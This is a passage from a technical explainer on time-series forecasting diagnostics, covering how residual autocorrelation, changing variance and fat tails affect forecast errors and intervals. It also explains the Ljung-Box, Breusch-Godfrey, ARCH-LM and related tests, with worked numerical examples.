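These residual autocorrelations are large enough to detect in a series of moderate length. With 200 observations, the lag-1 residual autocorrelation has a standard deviation of about 0.625/√200 = 0.044 if the AR(1) is correct, so −0.125 is nearly three standard deviations from zero. Yet the AR(1)'s RMSE is only 2% higher than the AR(2)'s, a difference too small to detect reliably with a 24-month holdout.

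The gap is small because, when the residual autocorrelations are small, a better model can reduce the error variance only by a share roughly equal to the sum of their squares. Here lags 1 and 2 contribute 0.016 and 0.019, and the later lags together add about 0.007. The total of 0.042 is close to the exact reduction of 4%. The RMSE is the square root of the error variance, so it falls by only about half that percentage. By this rule, removing a single autocorrelation of 0.1 lowers the RMSE by 0.5%, and removing one of 0.3 lowers it by about 5%.

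The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much the corticosteroid model could be improved. The Ljung-Box statistic is approximately the number of observations times the sum of squared autocorrelations. It exceeded its expected value by 21, and dividing that by the 204 observations gives about 0.10, so a model that captured all the remaining structure might have an error variance 10% lower and an RMSE 5% lower. The model that passed the test had a residual variance 5% lower, but it needed nine coefficients instead of six, and its holdout RMSE was 1.6% higher.

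Missed structure can have a larger effect than this. *Seasonal ARIMA models* also describes a quarterly index of European retail trade from 1996 to 2011. An ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1) model left a significant spike at lag 2 of the residual autocorrelations and nearly another at lag 3. Adding two moving-average terms removed both and, according to the figures in *ARIMA models*, reduced the residual variance from 0.188 to 0.156, or 17%. With 64 observations, that reduction is easily large enough to justify two more coefficients.

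### Autocorrelated residuals and stock levels

Autocorrelated residuals affect prediction intervals differently at different horizons. According to OTexts, the forecasts remain unbiased, but the intervals are usually wider than they need to be. One step ahead, the AR(1) above has an interval of ±2.00, compared with ±1.96 for the AR(2). On average, the wider interval still covers 95% of outcomes.

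The AR(1)'s forecast interval is less accurate after unusual values. If the series was at 3 two steps ago and at 0 one step ago, the AR(1) forecasts 0 but the AR(2) forecasts 0.6, so the AR(1)'s interval is centred too low and has a 91% chance of containing the next value.

Forecast errors accumulate at longer horizons. *Prediction intervals*, another section of the textbook, notes that the calculation for several steps ahead assumes uncorrelated residuals. Two steps ahead, the AR(1)'s error is uₜ₊₂ + 0.625uₜ₊₁. The two terms have a correlation of −0.125, so they partly cancel, and the true variance is 1.29. The standard formula treats them as uncorrelated and gives a variance of 1.45, which makes the interval about 6% too wide.

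Positive autocorrelation has the opposite effect, and the damage is greatest when the user needs a total over several periods. Suppose a shop's weekly demand follows an AR(1) with φ = 0.3, but its forecaster uses a constant mean and treats the residuals as white noise. The RMSE for one week ahead is only 5% higher than it could be. The shop, however, orders four weeks' stock at a time. In units of the weekly variance, the model gives the four-week total a variance of 4, while the true figure is

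4 + 2(3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3² + 0.3³) = 6.2

The standard deviation of the total is therefore 25% larger than the shop believes. If the shop sets its stock level aiming to run out in only 5% of periods, it will run out in about 9%.

### Changing variance does not alter the point forecast

Consider a GARCH(1,1) with ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. Its long-run variance is 0.05/(1 − 0.10 − 0.85) = 1. If today's variance is 1 and today's innovation is 4, then tomorrow's variance is

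0.05 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.5

The best forecast of tomorrow's innovation is still zero, as it would be after a quiet day. Suppose one forecaster uses an AR(1) with constant variance, and another uses an AR(1) with the same φ and this GARCH equation. Their point forecasts are identical every day, so their RMSEs are identical over any holdout. In practice, adding the GARCH equation slightly changes the estimate of φ, so the RMSEs differ a little.

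The correct 95% intervals differ greatly from the constant interval of ±1.96, as the table shows for normal innovations. The calm-period figures are based on innovations of about half a unit in size for several weeks, which lowers the variance to about 0.5.

| Situation | Variance | Correct interval | Coverage of ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 0.5 | ±1.39 | 99.4% |
| Average day | 1.0 | ±1.96 | 95% |
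| Day after a shock of 4 | 2.5 | ±3.10 | 78% |

Over many days the constant interval covers close to 95% of outcomes, because it covers too many on calm days and too few on turbulent ones. A forecaster who checks only the average coverage will find nothing wrong. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticised most earlier work for assuming constant variance even when this was clearly false, and for testing only average coverage.

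The misses come in clusters, so they harm a bank or trading firm more than you would expect from the average. On an average day, the loss has a 1% chance of crossing a limit set 2.33 standard deviations below the forecast. On the day after the shock, the chance is 7%. The expected variance then closes only 5% of its remaining gap to 1 each day, so half of the excess takes about two weeks to disappear. In the calm period, the chance is about 0.05%, and the firm holds capital against very unlikely losses.

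Financial returns often behave like this. Bollerslev's *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices* (1987) describes changes in speculative prices as mostly uncorrelated over time but with volatile and tranquil periods. The forecaster therefore has to examine the squared residuals as well. Engle had already called constant forecast variance an "implausible assumption" in the paper that introduced ARCH.

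### RMSE does not depend on the shape of the tails

Bollerslev's model also allowed the innovations to follow a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. A t-distributed variable with 5 degrees of freedom has quite heavy tails and a variance of 5/3, so dividing it by √(5/3) gives innovations with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the correct mean then has an expected squared error of 1, as with normal innovations.

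The usual 95% interval is also almost right. It covers 94.7% of these innovations, because the scaled t distribution has more probability than the normal both near zero and in the far tails, and less in between. The two happen to balance at about two standard deviations. Further out they don't, as this table of lower limits shows:

| Stated chance of a value below the limit | Normal limit | Actual chance | Correct limit |
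|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | 7.9% | −1.14 |
| 2.5% | −1.96 | 2.6% | −1.99 |
| 1% | −2.33 | 1.5% | −2.61 |
| 0.1% | −3.09 | 0.52% | −4.57 |

An investor who uses a normal distribution to set a 1-in-1,000 daily limit expects to cross it once in four years of trading. If the innovations are t-distributed, the investor will cross it about every nine months, and the correct limit is nearly 50% farther out. At the 10% level, the normal distribution puts the limit too far out, so a retailer's 80% intervals, which leave 10% in each tail, would be slightly too wide.

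Extreme innovations are also much more common than under a normal distribution. In the GARCH example, the probability of a shock of at least 4 in either direction is 1 in 16,000 if the innovations are normal with variance 1, but 1 in 280 under this t distribution.

A holdout is usually too short to reveal the problem. Over 24 months, the chance that no innovation falls below −3.09 is 98% under the normal distribution and 88% under the t. Under the t, even a year of daily data would contain no such value about a quarter of the time. The training period is longer, and a test of the shape of the residuals' distribution uses all the residuals, not only the most extreme ones.

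Fat tails make the holdout RMSE less precise. The variance of a squared innovation is 8 for this t distribution and 2 for the normal, so the standard error of the mean squared error is twice as large. With 24 points and a true mean squared error of 1, the standard error is 0.58 for the t and 0.29 for the normal. A forecaster who uses the RMSE to set the width of forecast intervals therefore needs a longer holdout when the tails are fat.

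### Calm and turbulent holdouts

When a series' variance changes over time, the holdout error depends on the variance during the holdout period. Suppose the holdout for the GARCH series falls in a calm period with an average variance of 0.5. Every reasonable model will have an RMSE of about 0.71, compared with a long-run value of 1. A forecaster who uses 0.71 as the standard deviation of future errors will get a 95% interval of ±1.39. That interval will cover 83% of outcomes when the variance returns to 1, and 62% on the day after a shock of 4.

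Basing the forecast interval on residuals from the whole training period is safer, since that period is more likely to include both calm and volatile conditions, but the interval still reflects only average volatility. A GARCH model can give an interval for current conditions, but a forecaster who looks only at an RMSE ranking has no reason to fit one.

If the holdout includes large shocks, one or two observations can determine the ranking. Suppose two models have errors of 4 and 3.5 in a month with a large shock. Their squared errors differ by 3.75, which adds 0.16 to the difference in mean squared error over 24 months. That is nearly four times the true gap between the AR(1) and AR(2) above.

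*Seasonal ARIMA models* says that the last few observations in the corticosteroid data look more variable than the earlier ones, possibly because the authorities revise the figures when pharmacies report sales late. If so, the holdout ranking partly measures how well each model predicted incomplete data.

The level of a series can also change in the holdout. *ARIMA models* includes a model of quarterly Australian cement production, fitted to data from 1988 to 2007. Its residuals looked like white noise, with an RMSE of 100 thousand tonnes. Over the next ten quarters, its forecasts had an RMSE of 216 thousand tonnes and were too high by 161 thousand on average. Forecasts up to ten quarters ahead should have larger errors than one-step residuals, but not such a large bias. Residual checks on the data to 2007 could not have revealed a change that came later. The change did show up in the holdout,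 where the exponential smoothing model used for comparison did about as badly, with an RMSE of 222 thousand tonnes.

### Standard errors

Some users want to know whether a predictor matters, as well as what will happen next. Faulty residuals can mislead them about the predictor even when the forecasts are good.

Suppose a series consists only of innovations from the GARCH model above, and an analyst fits an AR(1) to it. The true φ is zero. The usual formula gives its estimate a standard error of 1/√T, on the assumption that the size of today's innovation is unrelated to the size of yesterday's. If that were true, the product of the two squared innovations would average 1. Under the GARCH model it averages

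0.05 + 0.10 × 3.77 + 0.85 × 1.26 = 1.50

where 3.77 is the average fourth power of an innovation and 1.26 the average squared variance. The correct standard error is therefore √1.50 = 1.22 times the reported one. A test at the 5% level will find a significant effect of yesterday's value about 11% of the time, although none exists. Collecting more data does not help, since both standard errors shrink at the same rate.

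Hamilton (2008), in *Macroeconomics and ARCH*, showed that the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis can approach one as the sample grows, and that turbulent periods can have too much influence on the estimated mean. Ordinary least squares gives every observation the same weight, while a GARCH model gives less weight to observations with a high variance because they carry less information about the mean.

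In Econbrowser's *Macroeconomics and ARCH*, a summary for general readers, Hamilton applies this to how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. After 1979, rates appeared to respond strongly to the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce. But much of this effect came from the months when rates were most variable, and the estimated response was significantly smaller once a GARCH model gave those months less weight. Hamilton advises macroeconomists to check for ARCH effects even if they aren't interested in volatility.

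Changing variance does not affect the best point forecast if the coefficients are known, but a forecaster who has to estimate them can get better forecasts by modelling the variance, especially if the sample contains a short and very turbulent period.

### Who can ignore these faults?

Faulty residuals usually matter little to someone who needs only a single best guess and for whom errors in either direction are equally bad, such as an office that publishes a central projection of tax revenue. Small autocorrelations raise the projection's RMSE by a few per cent at most. Fat tails hardly matter either. With the t distribution above, least squares estimates have 25% more variance than the best available ones, but with 200 observations this raises the mean squared error by only about 0.001 per coefficient.

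Many users who ask for a point forecast need a different number, such as a quantile. Suppose a baker loses four times as much from being one loaf short as from having one left over. The most profitable number of loaves is the 80th percentile of demand, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. For a normal distribution, that is 0.84 standard deviations above the forecast. If the standard deviation changes from 1 to 1.58, as in the GARCH example, the baker's margin above the forecast should rise from 0.84 to 1.33. The baker therefore needs the correct variance even to choose a single number.

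Clean residuals do not guarantee accurate prediction intervals. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that the intervals tend to be too narrow because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to the old data suggests. Hyndman measured this for exponential smoothing models in a 2002 paper, and reports in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* that intervals with a stated coverage of 95% covered only 71% to 87% of holdout observations in some cases.

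A Monash University paper by Snyder, Ord and Koehler repeats Chatfield's list of possible causes, which includes non-normal innovations, outliers, a wrong choice of model and error in the estimated parameters. Residual checks can help with the first three. They can't detect estimation error, but this has little effect on one-step-ahead forecasts when the model is small and the series is long. For example, estimating two coefficients from 100 observations adds about 2% to the variance of the forecast error, and so about 1% to the correct width of the interval. Residual checks also can't detect a change that occurs after the training data end, as one did in the cement series.

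## How does the Ljung-Box test detect leftover autocorrelation?

The Ljung-Box test adds up the squared autocorrelations of the residuals and compares the total with what white noise would give. It can therefore detect autocorrelations that are too large as a group, even when each one stays inside the bands on an autocorrelation plot.

George Box and David Pierce published the first version in 1970. Their statistic is

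Q = T(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_K²)

where T is the number of residuals, rₖ their autocorrelation at lag k, and K the number of lags in the test. In a long series of independent values, each autocorrelation has a variance of about 1/T, so each term of Q averages 1. The total then follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, which has a mean of K. A total far above K is evidence of autocorrelation somewhere among the K lags, though it doesn't show where.

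### Why fitting a model uses up degrees of freedom

Residuals from a correct model give a smaller total than true white noise. Take an AR(1). Least squares chooses the estimate of φ that makes the residuals uncorrelated with the predictor, yₜ₋₁. That predictor is itself a sum of earlier innovations with weights 1, φ, φ² and so on, so the residual autocorrelations must nearly satisfy

r₁ + φr₂ + φ²r₃ + … = 0

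The first lag has the largest weight and loses the most freedom. Davis and Fernandes (2024), in *Sample Splitting and Assessing Goodness-of-fit of Time Series*, give the variance at lag k in a long series as

[1 − (1 − φ²)φ^(2k−2)]/T

With φ = 0.5, the standard deviations of the autocorrelations at the first three lags are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98 times those of white noise. The correlation between the first two autocorrelations is −0.83, according to a table in *Model Diagnostics*.

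Adding these variances over K lags and multiplying by T gives the average of Q, which is K − 1 + φ^(2K). For φ = 0.5 and five lags, the average is 4.001, so estimating one coefficient has removed almost exactly one degree of freedom. For an ARMA(p,q) model, the analyst compares Q with a chi-square distribution with K − p − q degrees of freedom.

The subtraction is less accurate when φ is near 1 and the test uses few lags. For φ = 0.9 and five lags, Q averages 4.35, so a test with 4 degrees of freedom gives slightly too many false alarms. Cryer and Chan therefore advise choosing K large enough that an innovation has almost no effect on the series K steps later.

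Davis and Fernandes propose a way to avoid the subtraction. The analyst estimates the coefficients from the first half of the series, then uses them to calculate residuals for the whole series. In large samples, the effects of estimation error cancel, and for ARMA models the residual autocorrelations behave like those of white noise at every lag. The analyst can then use K degrees of freedom, but the coefficients are estimated from only half the data. *Generalized Spectral Testing with Sample Splitting* (2026) extends the idea to nonlinear models of the mean, and *Diagnostic Checking for Wasserstein Autoregression* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to series in which each observation is a probability distribution.

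Subtracting the number of fitted parameters from the degrees of freedom is appropriate only when the data used to fit the model overlap with the data used to test it. If a forecaster fits an AR(1) to the first half of a series and tests only the one-step errors from the second half, Q averages about K + 1, because the error in the estimate of φ is unrelated to the innovations under test and adds to the autocorrelations. With 96 months for fitting and 24 in the holdout, Q exceeds K by only about 0.25 on average. The forecaster should therefore subtract nothing when testing one-step holdout errors.

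### The Ljung-Box weights

In short series Q is too small even for pure white noise. The autocorrelation at lag k has T − k products in its numerator but T squares in its denominator. Dufour (2008), in *ARIMA model validation*, gives its variance as (T − k)/(T(T + 2)), which is less than 1/T. With 100 observations and 20 lags, Q averages 17.5 instead of 20, so the test overlooks too many inadequate models. Ljung and Box (1977), in *On a Measure of Lack of Fit in Time Series Models*, studied the problem, and the statistic that now has their names divides each squared autocorrelation by its own variance:

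Q* = T(T + 2)[r₁²/(T − 1) + r₂²/(T − 2) + … + r_K²/(T − K)]

Suppose an analyst fits an AR(1) to 100 observations, estimates φ at −0.62, and finds these residual autocorrelations:

| Lag | Autocorrelation | Contribution to Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.34 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 10.96 |

None of the five residual autocorrelations crosses the usual band of ±0.196, but the Ljung-Box test rejects the hypothesis that all five are zero at the 5% level. With 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 9.49 and the p-value is 0.027. The older Box-Pierce statistic, Q, is 10.46, with a p-value of 0.033.

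At lag 1, the narrower band for a fitted AR(1) is ±0.12, so the autocorrelation of 0.17 is well outside it. But an analyst would have to calculate that band, since most software draws only the usual one.

### Which parameters count?

If the analyst in the example forgets to subtract one degree of freedom for the autoregressive coefficient, the test uses 5 degrees of freedom. The critical value then rises to 11.07 and the p-value to 0.052, so the model passes.

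This mistake is easy to make because software often leaves the subtraction to the user. R's Box.test function has an argument for it, fitdf (Trapletti, *Box.test*). According to MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test*, MATLAB users should reduce the degrees of freedom themselves when the series consists of residuals. R's standard diagnostic plot for ARIMA models, tsdiag, made no subtraction (Rossignol, 2008, *Box.test degrees of freedom*), so it would have shown the 0.052.

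The count includes seasonal and non-seasonal autoregressive and moving-average coefficients, but Dufour notes that it excludes the constant. An error in the constant shifts every residual by the same amount. This shift is unrelated to past innovations, so it has almost no effect on the autocorrelations in a long series.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook used to include the constant in the number of parameters subtracted from the lags to get the test's degrees of freedom. A thread on a forum for R users, also titled *ARIMA*, explains the change. A reader asked about the model of Australian cement production, for which the book had subtracted six, counting five ARMA coefficients and a drift term. The textbook's side replied that the original Ljung-Box paper did not count the constant, and that it isn't clear what to subtract for models other than ARIMA. With 16 lags, the cement test now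 has 11 degrees of freedom instead of 10. According to OTexts' *Changelog*, the earlier edition now subtracts parameters only for ARIMA models.

### How many lags?

The number of lags can matter more than the degrees of freedom. Suppose the analyst in the example had used ten lags, and the next five autocorrelations were typical in size for noise. They would raise Q* by about 5, to 16. This is below the critical value of 16.9 for 9 degrees of freedom, so the model would now pass the test it failed with five lags.

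In *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Grigoletto and Lisi (2026) list several rules of thumb for choosing the number of lags and say that none has proved best in general. Ljung recommended five lags in 1986, Shumway and Stoffer's textbook uses 20, and Tsay's uses the natural logarithm of T. The table compares these with the rules of Rob Hyndman and Patrick Burns for a non-seasonal series.

| Rule | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
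|---|---|---|---|
| Ljung: 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tsay: ln T | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Hyndman: 10 or T/5, whichever is less | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shumway and Stoffer: 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Burns: no more than 5% of T | 2 | 5 | 25 |

Hyndman (2014), in *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, explains that the textbook's original advice, ten lags for non-seasonal data and two full seasons for seasonal data, was based on the test's power. The test should use enough lags to include any troublesome correlation, and seasonal models often leave some at multiples of the seasonal period. *Check that residuals from a time series model look like white noise*, the documentation for R's checkresiduals function, gives the limit of T/5 for short series. The function also uses at least three more lags than the number of parameters subtracted, so that some degrees of freedom always remain. For the monthly corticosteroid sales,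 the rule gives 24 lags, and the model passed the test at that length but failed it at 36.

The stricter rule comes from Burns (2002), in *Robustness of the Ljung-Box Test and its Rank Equivalent*. Burns generated 10,000 series of normal white noise at each of several lengths and checked whether the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for white noise. With 100 observations and five lags, they were. With 15 lags, the distribution differed from an even one by up to 2.1 percentage points, and with 50 lags by up to 5.8. Burns concluded that the test begins to deteriorate when the number of lags exceeds about 5% of the length of the series.

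Hyndman considers this too strict. An analyst who tests at the 5% level needs 5% of p-values to fall below 0.05, and the spread of the rest does not matter. Hyndman simulated 10,000 white-noise series at each of four lengths and measured the rate of false alarms. With ten lags, the rate was about 6.5% for 50 observations and 6% for 100. For 20 observations, the test worked reasonably well with up to about five lags, and for 1,000 observations, the rate was not far from 5% even with 100 lags.

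Hyndman's argument is the better one for a test at a fixed significance level. Burns's ceiling is also impractical in short series, because with 50 observations it allows only two lags, which leaves no degrees of freedom for an ARMA(1,1). But both simulations tested raw noise instead of residuals from a fitted model, so neither shows how well subtracting p + q from the degrees of freedom works in short series. Under either rule, analysts should fix the number of lags before looking at any p-values, since otherwise they can easily find a number that gives the answer they want.

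Burns also examined fat-tailed data. With five lags and 100 observations, the p-values were uneven by up to 3.4 points for a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and by up to 49 points for a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no variance. Applying the same test to the ranks of the residuals reduced these gaps to 1.0 and 1.6 points, with very little loss of power when the data were normal. Variance that changes over time can also distort the false-alarm rate, according to *Robust Tests for White Noise and Cross-Correlation* (2020).

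### Power in short series and in long ones

The AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 shows how much data the test needs. An AR(1) fitted to it leaves residual autocorrelations whose squares sum to about 0.042, so the expected value of Q* is roughly the degrees of freedom plus 0.042T, where T is the number of observations. With ten lags and 500 observations, this is 9 + 21 = 30, far above the critical value of 16.9. With 100 observations, it is about 13, which is below the critical value.

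The table gives the approximate chance of detecting the missing lag at the 5% level. The last column gives that chance when an analyst fits the AR(2) and tests whether its second coefficient is zero.

| Observations | Ljung-Box, 5 lags | Ljung-Box, 10 lags | Test of second coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 13% | 30% |
| 100 | 32% | 23% | 53% |
| 200 | 60% | 47% | 82% |
| 500 | 96% | 92% | over 99% |

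The Ljung-Box test does better with five lags than with ten here because nearly all the autocorrelation is at the first two. Every further lag raises the critical value but adds little to the statistic. The test of the coefficient does even better because it checks only for the fault that is present. An analyst who suspects a particular fault should test for it directly. The Ljung-Box test is more useful when the analyst has no specific alternative in mind.

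In a short series, then, passing the test is weak evidence that the model is adequate. Cryer and Chan fit an AR(1) to 35 measurements of colour from an industrial process. The model passes easily, with a Q* of 0.28 over six lags and a p-value of 0.998. But with 35 observations, the test would catch the missing lag in the AR(2) example only about 12% of the time. When Cryer and Chan add a second autoregressive term, they estimate its coefficient at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.18, so the data are compatible with a coefficient anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.46.

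In a very long series, by contrast, a model can fail the test because of autocorrelation too small to matter. Suppose a model of 100,000 readings leaves a residual autocorrelation of 0.02 at one lag. Correcting it would lower the RMSE by about 0.02%, which no user would notice, yet the autocorrelation adds 40 to Q* and the model fails decisively. Few models of real data are accurate enough to avoid this. Hyndman expects residuals to fail whenever there are enough data, and says the only question is whether the analyst can find a better model, which sometimes isn't possible. The p-value can't answer that. The possible reduction in error variance is a better guide, and can be estimated as in the corticosteroid example, by subtracting the degrees of freedom from Q* and dividing the result by T.

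### Passing with the wrong model

*White Noise and Its Misapplications* (Hassani, Mashhad and colleagues, 2025) simulated 5,000 series from an ARMA(2,2) and selected a model for each in two ways. Choosing the smallest model that passed the Ljung-Box test at the 5% level found the correct orders 51% of the time, so nearly half of these models passed with the wrong orders. Using auto.arima to search for the lowest BIC found the correct orders 27% of the time, and 62% of the models chosen this way failed the Ljung-Box test over five lags.

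The comparison probably makes BIC look worse than it is. The autoregressive coefficients were 0.1 and 0.89, which makes the series close to a random walk, and auto.arima may difference such a series before it considers any orders. But the Ljung-Box result doesn't depend on auto.arima. Different ARMA models can produce nearly the same autocorrelations, and the test can't distinguish a wrong model from the right one if both leave almost no autocorrelation in the residuals.

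Hassani and colleagues also argue that white noise in samples differs from white noise in theory. The sample autocorrelations of any series add up to exactly −1/2 over all possible lags, because deviations from the sample mean sum to zero. Squaring that sum gives the squared deviations plus twice the products at every lag, which must also total zero. The autocorrelations therefore can't all be independent with a mean of zero. They call this a fundamental contradiction and question the usual confidence bands.

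The effect is very small at the lags analysts use. In a series of 1,000 independent values, the average autocorrelation at short lags is about −0.001, compared with a standard deviation of 0.032. Hassani and colleagues simulated 5,000 such series and found that the correlations between autocorrelations at different lags, up to lag 25, ranged from about −0.04 to 0.04. Chance would produce much the same range, because with 5,000 series the estimated correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.014, and a few of the 300 pairs of lags should reach 0.04. The constraint matters more in a series of 20 observations, where the average at lag 1 is −0.05.

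### Forecasts more than one step ahead

The test belongs on one-step errors, because forecasts for longer horizons have autocorrelated errors even if the model is perfect. Take an AR(1) with a known φ and forecasts two steps ahead. The error is

yₜ₊₂ − φ²yₜ = εₜ₊₂ + φεₜ₊₁

The next month's forecast has the error εₜ₊₃ + φεₜ₊₂. Both errors contain εₜ₊₂, an innovation that arrived after both forecasts, so their correlation is φ/(1 + φ²), or 0.49 when φ = 0.8. With 100 errors, this one autocorrelation adds about 25 to Q*, more than the critical value of 18.3 for ten lags.

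Even when a model is correct, its h-step-ahead forecast errors are generally autocorrelated up to lag h − 1, because errors from forecasts made fewer than h steps apart share at least one unforeseeable innovation. They are not autocorrelated at lag h or beyond. For example, when a monthly random walk is forecast twelve months ahead, each error is the sum of twelve innovations. Consecutive errors share eleven of these, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 11/12.

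Holdout forecasts made from a single starting point have the same problem. If an AR(1) model forecasts all 24 months at once, each error equals φ times the previous error plus a new innovation. The errors therefore follow an AR(1) process, and a Ljung-Box test on enough of them will reject the true model.

A forecaster who has only h-step errors can still examine the autocorrelations from lag h onwards, but the usual bands are too narrow. If the true autocorrelations are zero beyond lag q, the sample autocorrelations at those later lags have variance (1 + 2Σρₖ²)/T, where the sum runs over the first q lags. In the two-step example, this widens the bands by about 21%.

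### Breusch-Godfrey and Monti

The Breusch-Godfrey test, from 1978, works for models with predictors, including past values of the series. The analyst regresses the residuals on all the model's predictors and the previous K residuals. If there is no autocorrelation, the number of observations times the R² of this regression approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom. The analyst doesn't need to subtract anything from K, because including the predictors already accounts for the estimation of their coefficients.

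For an AR(1), a Breusch-Godfrey test with one lag is almost the same as testing the second coefficient of an AR(2). The previous residual is yₜ₋₁ minus a multiple of yₜ₋₂, and the regression already contains yₜ₋₁, so the residual adds only yₜ₋₂. The test's power is therefore close to the values in the last column of the power table. The Ljung-Box test can't use a single lag here because it would have zero degrees of freedom.

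Anna Monti's 1994 test uses the same formula and degrees of freedom as Ljung-Box but replaces the autocorrelations with partial autocorrelations. Grigoletto and Lisi report that Monti's test is more powerful when the model has too few moving-average terms, and that neither test is better in every case.

### Seasonal lags

Seasonal data make the choice of lags harder. Suppose a model of monthly data leaves an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 12 in 200 residuals. This adds 8.6 to Q*. Over 24 consecutive lags, the critical value is 12.4 above the average for white noise, so the test will often miss the seasonal autocorrelation. If the test covers only lags 12, 24 and 36, the critical value is only 4.8 above the average. Both figures ignore the subtraction for fitted coefficients. In 1978 Ian McLeod showed that the Ljung-Box test remains valid when it uses only seasonal lags, with the number of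 seasonal coefficients subtracted.

The seasonal version does not test short lags, so an analyst would need a second test for those, and running two tests raises the overall rate of false alarms. Grigoletto and Lisi found that faults at short lags also affect the seasonal test. They simulated series of 500 observations with a season of four periods and fitted models that had the right seasonal terms but no short-term ones. The residuals had almost no autocorrelation at the seasonal lags, yet a seasonal Ljung-Box test at the 5% level rejected between 13% and 32% of the models. Part of the reason is that autocorrelation at short lags makes the estimates at longer lags more variable, as in the variance formula for h-step errors above.

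Grigoletto and Lisi propose a single Ljung-Box test over any chosen set of lags, such as the first five lags together with the first five multiples of each season. The degrees of freedom are the number of lags minus the total number of ARMA coefficients, seasonal and non-seasonal. The test also works for series with several seasons, such as hourly data with daily and weekly cycles, for which they found no existing test.

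A simulation study applied the generalised Ljung-Box test to 2,000 series for each of many models, with seasons of four and seven periods and lengths of 250, 500 and 1,000 observations. At the 5% level, the test rejected between 3.8% and 5.9% of correctly specified models. When the fitted model left out a short-term autoregressive coefficient of 0.3, the test detected the omission in 92% of series of 250 observations. It detected a missing coefficient of 0.1 in only 17% of series of that length and in 55% of series of 1,000.

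Grigoletto and Lisi then applied the test to eight weeks of hourly traffic on Madrid's M-40 ring road, a total of 1,344 observations. A few residual autocorrelations from their chosen model were outside the usual bands. The test covered the first eight lags, five multiples of 24 hours and five multiples of 168. Subtracting the model's five coefficients left 13 degrees of freedom. Q* was 16.4 and the p-value 0.23, so the model passed. The textbook rule, the smaller of two full seasons and T/5, would have used 268 consecutive lags, making it hard to detect any daily or weekly pattern the model had missed. But the fifth weekly multiple is lag 840, where the autocorrelation rests on at most 504 pairs of hours, and eight weeks of data provide little evidence about correlations five weeks apart.

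## How are GARCH models chosen, and how are they checked?

The Ljung-Box test looks for correlation between residuals, so it can miss variance that changes over time. To detect changing variance, a forecaster tests the squared residuals for correlation. If the test finds any, the forecaster fits several GARCH models, chooses one, and tests its residuals. The lecture notes *Quantitative methods in finance* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) also present the test for ARCH effects first, then GARCH models, then model checks. Choosing a GARCH model is harder than choosing an ARMA model because forecasters never observe the variance they are forecasting.

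### Testing for ARCH effects

Engle's ARCH-LM test, from the 1982 paper that introduced ARCH, checks whether large residuals tend to follow large residuals of either sign. The analyst fits a model of the mean, squares its residuals, and regresses each square on the q squares before it:

e²ₜ = a₀ + a₁e²ₜ₋₁ + … + a_q e²ₜ₋q + error

If the variance is constant, past squares don't help predict the next one, and the coefficients a₁ to a_q are all zero. The test statistic is T times the R² of this regression. Under constant variance it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with q degrees of freedom. (LM stands for Lagrange multiplier, a type of test for which the analyst needs to fit only the simpler of two models.)

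Suppose there are 500 residuals, the regression uses five lags, and its R² is 0.03. The statistic is 500 × 0.03 = 15. The 5% critical value for 5 degrees of freedom is 11.07, so the test rejects constant variance, with a p-value of about 0.01. Even an R² this small is unlikely to arise by chance. With 500 observations, five useless predictors would give an R² of 1% on average and exceed 2.2% only one time in twenty. Some programs multiply by 495 because the first five residuals lack a full set of lags, which gives 14.85 and the same conclusion.

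A rejection does not identify the right model. The regression has the form of an ARCH model with five lags, but the test will also reject for a GARCH(1,1) series, and it may reject for a series with constant variance if the model of its mean is wrong.

The McLeod-Li test, from 1983, is a Ljung-Box test on the squared residuals. The formula is the same, but rₖ is now the correlation between squares k steps apart. For the residuals of an ARMA model with constant variance, the analyst compares the total over K lags with a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, and subtracts nothing for the fitted coefficients. For an AR(1), the reason is visible in the algebra. The residual is εₜ + (φ − φ̂)yₜ₋₁, and its square is

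ε²ₜ + 2(φ − φ̂)εₜyₜ₋₁ + (φ − φ̂)²y²ₜ₋₁

The last term is tiny in a long series. The middle term averages to zero whatever happened earlier, because the innovation εₜ is as likely to be positive as negative. Estimating φ therefore has almost no effect on the autocorrelations of the squares. MathWorks' guide *Residual diagnostics* suggests plotting these autocorrelations before running the ARCH-LM test.

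### How many lags?

The squares of a GARCH(1,1) series are autocorrelated at every lag. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the autocorrelation is 0.179 at lag 1 and shrinks by only 5% with each further lag. Extra lags therefore add some information, but they also raise the critical value. The table shows the R² that the ARCH-LM regression would have in a very long series of this kind. The last column shows how far R² must exceed q/T, its average for pure noise, for the test to reject with 250 observations.

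| Lags | R² in a very long series | Excess over noise needed to reject, T = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 4.6% |

Five lags give the widest margin of the four, with an R² more than three times the level needed. A single lag does slightly worse because it omits most of the evidence. The last ten lags add only 0.3 points of R² while raising the threshold by 1.3. For monthly or hourly data, the analyst might also include the seasonal lags, since high volatility can recur at the same time of day or year.

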